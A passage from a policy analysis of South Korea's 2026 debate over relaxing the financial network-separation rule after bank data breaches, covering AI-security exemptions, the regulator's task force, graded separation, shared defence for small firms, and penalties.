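That brought the total to 23 firms, about 4 per cent of the roughly 580 that the FSC had ordered to check their systems. KB Kookmin was now the only one of the five big banks without an exemption. Its breach may have counted against it. 서 put the number of affected customers at 2,091, nearly 18 times the 119 reported in October. But someone in the industry told 서 that the exact reason was unknown and that it was probably just the order in which exemptions were granted. If the breach was the reason, the FSC withheld a defensive tool from a bank that had just shown it needed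 better defences.

Meanwhile, the plan to lift the rule completely had resumed. On 26 October Lee Seok, the head of digital finance at the FSS, told a conference that lifting it completely was under review for firms with advanced AI security, according to *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"* (이진실, 2026). On 5 November the FSC's chairman announced a task force to design a replacement for the rule. *"AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동* (김, 2026) described the task force's subject as lifting the rule completely. Park reported that the task force would set the procedures and entry criteria by the first quarter of 2027, and that the firms best able to manage cyber risks could move first. Its members come from the FSC, the FSS, the FSI, the science ministry, the National Intelligence Service, financial firms and private security companies or research bodies.

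On 18 November the FSC also published draft rules that would require every financial firm to find and list all its computer systems. Firms with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 permanent staff would have to check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, according to *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* (류, 2026). The FSC wants the rules in force by the end of March 2027, about when the task force is due to finish.

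The plan of 1 December, which was mainly meant to widen the use of AI in finance, confirmed that firms with strong security would no longer have to follow the network separation rule. 도 (2026) reported in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* that the FSC would also relax consent rules for personal credit data and run trials of AI agents that make transactions for customers. A group led by the FSC's vice chairman was to start work that month, with AI security as one of its five subjects.

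The ten firms in the first round have no-action letters that last a year from the firms' selection in June 2026. If the task force reports at the end of March, the FSC will have less than three months to change the rule or extend the letters before those firms have to disconnect their AI tools. The easiest way to avoid a gap would be to continue the temporary exemptions, an option the FSC left open in September.

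### Do the breaches count for or against the rule?

Supporters of lifting network separation point out that it did not prevent the breaches. Its defenders reply that the attackers got no further than the supporting network, so separation may have protected the most important financial data. 박 and 조 also reported this view.

The first argument is weak because the rule is meant to protect the internal systems that hold customer and transaction data, as The Investor, a Korean business news site, explained in July. The attackers entered pages that outsiders have to reach, which the rule was never meant to protect. The leaks do show that a bank can follow the rule and still lose sensitive data.

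The defenders' argument from the untouched core assumes that the attackers tried to reach it, which the published accounts do not establish. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an intruder in the supporting network has a 20 per cent chance of trying to reach the core, and that good separation stops 90 per cent of such attempts while poor separation stops half. The core would then stay untouched 98 per cent of the time with good separation and 90 per cent with poor separation. Someone who started with even odds that the separation was good should raise that estimate only to 52 per cent after learning that the core was untouched. The result will be similar whenever attempts on the core are rare.

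The breaches also provide little evidence about how dangerous the exemptions are. Shinhan and Hana both had an exemption, but the intruders entered through a loan agents' service and a sales support system. No published account suggests that they used a connection to an outside AI service.

The breaches are better evidence about the controls that would replace the rule. Without a physical barrier, a bank has to rely more on checking identities, limiting what each account can do and knowing which of its systems outsiders can reach, and those controls failed in September. *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (이진실, 2026) reported calls for regulators to verify that such controls work in practice before they ease the rule. These failures are a good reason for caution, at least at the banks that lost data, because a bank that failed to protect a lookup page might also fail to protect a new connection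 to its computer room.

### How much does AI defence need the rule to go?

The argument for lifting network separation is mostly about future attacks. Outside AI models can read large amounts of source code and find flaws that older methods miss, and cloud services can search a bank's records for signs of an intruder. On 8 October Park Min-kyu, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, reportedly told the FSC chairman that banks needed AI to analyse huge access logs in real time, and that network separation hindered this. Kim Jin-hwi, an executive at Naver Cloud, told an FSI conference on 12 November that existing security procedures could not keep up with AI-driven attacks. His company would gain customers if banks moved to the cloud, but officials and bank security staff had said much the same.

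How far the rule obstructs a bank depends on what it wants to do with AI.

| Use of AI | Does it need an exemption? | Could it have helped in September? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing web pages from outside | Probably not | Yes, if the test included the weak pages |
| Running an open-weight model on the bank's own computers | No | Possibly, though these models are weaker than the best closed ones |
| Having an outside model read source code held in the computer room | Yes | Possibly, by finding the faulty identity check |
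| Sending server records to an outside service that looks for intruders | Yes | Possibly, by noticing the mass copying of records sooner |

The old rule therefore let every bank use the most obvious defence against these breaches, which was to test the weak pages from outside. Exemptions matter more for reading source code and detecting intruders. But Shinhan took 15 hours to notice the attacks and Hana took almost 42, even though both had permission to use outside AI, so permission alone achieved little in the first few months.

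None of the uses in the table requires ending the rule entirely, and the June letters already cover all of them. The letters' main weakness, as Park explained, is that they are temporary and narrow. The FSC could fix this by making the security exemption permanent and keeping the rest of the rule.

Ending network separation entirely would mostly add AI uses outside security, such as customer service and credit decisions. Financial firms already used an average of 6.9 AI services each, 24 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 이진실's report on the October conference. The added uses may be worth having for business reasons, but the threat of AI hacking doesn't justify them. Connecting more systems to the internet for a better chatbot gives attackers more targets.

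### The case for keeping some separation

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, opposes scrapping network separation. He told Park that it had helped stop intrusions from spreading to critical financial systems, and that every connection to an outside system gives hackers another chance to break in. He would set the degree of separation according to how important the systems and data are. He also thinks regulators should focus less on a deadline and more on each firm's internal controls and the systems it connects to the outside.

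If each connection has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, a bank with 50 connections has a 39 per cent chance of at least one such flaw. Adding one more for an AI security service raises the chance to 40 per cent. Adding 50 more, as lifting the whole rule might do over time, raises it to 63 per cent. Hwang's warning is therefore a much stronger argument against lifting the whole rule than against a security exemption.

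The calculation leaves out how much damage an attacker could do through each connection. A flaw in a minor website might expose a few hundred names, while a flaw in a connection to the computer room could give an attacker access to accounts. The security exemption adds few connections, but some lead to very sensitive systems. That supports Hwang's idea of grading the controls by what they protect.

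Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, reached a similar conclusion in response to people who wanted stricter separation because AI had made hacking easier. His column, *AI 시대, 다시 망을 끊는 것이 답인가* (Kim Seung-joo, 2026), was published on 18 September, twelve days before the first breach came to light. He conceded that cutting every computer off from the internet might be the surest defence, but argued that it works only under two conditions.

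One is that an organisation knows everything on its network and how it all connects. In practice, staff set up temporary servers and link separate networks for maintenance, and nobody keeps track. Kim's example was the hacking of a Korean telecommunications company in 2025. Investigators found connections between networks that the company had thought were closed, and two temporary servers it did not know about, which held personal data.

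He also cited a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which 75 per cent of knowledge workers used AI at work and 78 per cent of those users brought their own tools. Multiplying the two shares suggests that 58.5 per cent of knowledge workers used AI that their employer did not choose. The survey was international and covered all kinds of office work, so the share at Korean banks could be much lower.

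Kim's other condition is that the AI inside a closed network must be as good as the best in the world. An isolated organisation has to build its own models or install open ones, and it falls behind if these are weaker. He pointed to Samsung Electronics, which used to severely restrict outside AI for security reasons. The company now keeps its own model for confidential work and lets staff use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for other work.

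The second condition may be too strict for defence. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a bank that used an open-weight model in September would still have had a better tool than anybody had at the start of the year. It would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a newer model, but the September attacker did not need a newer model.

The breaches support his first condition more strongly, since some of the entry points were in test and temporary systems, which are easy to lose track of. But lifting the rule quickly would be dangerous, because a bank that has lost track of its systems can't decide which ones are safe to connect. The new duty to list every system is therefore a sensible precondition for lifting the rule. The FSC could require a firm to complete its list, and have someone else check it, before the rule stops applying to it.

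Kim proposed moving as soon as possible to the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), a government scheme that sets the level of protection according to how important the information is. Secrets that affect national security stay behind a strict barrier, while other systems can connect to the internet under suitable controls. He and Hwang therefore want much the same arrangement, but Kim wants to change quickly and Hwang wants each firm to prove itself first.

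The evidence favours this middle course over either extreme. A bank's account systems could stay physically separate except for a few closely monitored connections to security tools, while less sensitive systems could have looser restrictions. The breaches show that sensitivity has to depend on the data as well as the system. Shinhan's lookup service would have had weak protection if it had been graded by its importance to daily operations, even though attackers could use it to reach customers' incomes and resident registration numbers.

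Speakers at the FSI's November conference described what might replace network separation. Heo Se-kyung, a department head at the FSI, called for continuous checks on users, as zero trust requires. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president of the American security company Illumio, argued that separation does little to limit the damage once someone has broken in, so firms should control the routes to core systems. Illumio sells software to do this, but the advice also fits the tests in which AI agents were better at breaking in than at moving between sections of a network.

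Jeon Sang-mi, a partner at the consultancy PwC, advised firms to plan their investment in stages of three to five years before the rule disappears completely, according to 이도훈 (2026), in *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제*. She said they could keep much of what they had already bought but would have to rearrange and add to it. The FSC's task force has about five months to write its plan, which is feasible only if the plan gives firms much longer to carry it out.

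### What about the smaller firms?

A phased plan that starts with the strongest firms does little for the weakest ones. Savings banks average about six security staff. Watching a network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. That would leave the average savings bank with fewer than two people for patches, tests, access rights and everything else.

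About 40,000 records reportedly leaked from Yegaram Savings Bank, compared with fewer than 26,000 at Shinhan, so Yegaram accounts for most of the data lost in the first week of the crisis.

Park Min-kyu proposed that the FSC lead a shared AI defence for smaller firms, and the chairman promised to look into it. Neither described in detail how it would work. In one possible design, each firm would send its access records to a common centre, where AI would look for unusual activity and staff would warn the firm. After spotting an attack at one firm, the centre could also immediately tell the others which internet addresses to block. This could have helped some of the first seven victims, because investigators found the same addresses at several of them.

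In May the authorities planned a Financial AI Security Research Center inside the FSI to develop defences, analyse new threats and train specialists, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes*. The network separation rule has allowed some connections to particular outside organisations since 2015, so a shared centre like this might not have to wait until network separation ends. Small firms would also not each need to secure their own link to a commercial AI service.

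A shared centre would hold records from many firms and might have connections into all of them, so a break-in there could do more harm than one at any savings bank. The centre also couldn't repair a firm's software, so someone at the firm would still have to act on its warnings. Too many false alarms would use up the time of the few people available.

In the column *금융권 AI 보안망, 당국에 기대서만은 안 된다*, 이은서 (2026) argued that every firm has to strengthen its own security as outside connections multiply, but that small and medium-sized firms urgently need official help because they lack specialists and money. Public money is easier to justify for a shared centre than for the large banks, because the eight banks that published their 2025 security budgets left 123 billion won unspent.

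### Would heavier penalties help?

Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, thinks Korea relies too much on punishment. He told Lee (2026), in *Fines won't fix problem*, that hacked firms "are victims, too". Their budgets and skills vary widely, and he does not believe they can on their own hold off increasingly sophisticated AI attacks. He accepts that tougher penalties may push firms to improve their security, but says fining them after a breach does little about the underlying problem.

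Lim wants a national task force led by the presidential office, including the National Intelligence Service, the science ministry and the trade and industry ministry. He argues that the threat extends beyond finance, since an attack on a semiconductor company, for example, could hurt the whole economy. Lee reported that the financial authorities had detected large-scale scanning of financial systems from internet addresses associated with North Korea, although Lim warned that attackers can disguise their location. The government would have to investigate any foreign state's involvement, because a bank cannot.

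The task force the FSC announced a week later includes two of the bodies Lim named, but it covers only finance and, as far as the announcement shows, reports to no one above the FSC. It may be enough to replace a financial regulation, but it would be less useful against an attacker who moves from banks to factories.

Lim also proposes that the task force develop an open Korean security platform based on "cognitive zero trust", in which AI continuously assesses each user's behaviour and changes their access rights when something looks wrong. If an account that normally opens 20 applicants' records a day suddenly requests thousands, the system could cut it off within minutes. This could have limited the leak at Shinhan, where the intruder repeatedly entered lookup values. But a fixed limit on the number of lookups might have done the same without AI, and a bank could introduce one much sooner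 than the task force could develop a national platform.

He also said that AI agents leave almost no traces, but the session histories on the attacker's open servers contradict this.

The case for penalties is that a firm does not bear all the losses from a leak. When criminals use leaked data on customers' incomes and phone numbers to deceive them, the customers may lose money, so a firm that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its customers. A large enough penalty can correct this. Suppose a repair costs 1 billion won and lowers the chance of a breach from 10 to 5 per cent. A firm that cared only about the fine would pay for the repair if the fine was above 20 billion won.

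Penalties also suit the kind of failure that investigators found. Lim's argument is strongest for an attack that a well-run firm could not have stopped, and much weaker when a firm leaves a known flaw open or lets an intruder return two days after the first attempt. According to Financial News, the FSS in September blamed several recent incidents on missing security patches, active accounts belonging to former employees and poor encryption, none of which takes advanced AI to fix.

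The drawback is that a firm facing a heavy fine for every reported breach has a reason to look less carefully and report less. The FSS's September plan partly avoids this. It would consider lighter sanctions for minor incidents when firms find and fix their own failings, and act sternly when a superficial self-check leads to a large incident. Punishing neglect rather than the breach itself answers much of Lim's objection. But this approach depends on inspectors telling a serious check from a superficial one, which is hard when about 580 firms report on themselves.

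In October the FSC also said it would make chief executives and boards more accountable for security. On 5 November its chairman ordered chief executives to set up emergency response teams immediately and said that a financial firm unable to protect its customers' information and property had already lost its reason to exist, according to 류 (2026), in *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방*. Holding executives personally responsible may work better than fining the firm, because shareholders ultimately pay the fine.

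Strict liability, under which a financial firm may have to compensate a customer even if it was not at fault, could also help people whose data leaked. In June the FSC said the government would quickly introduce it for phishing, including fraudulent phone calls. The proposal did not cover data leaks, but it would give banks a stronger reason to detect the frauds that follow them. However, the bank that compensates the victim may not be the firm that lost the data, so another firm could end up paying for a careless lender's leak.
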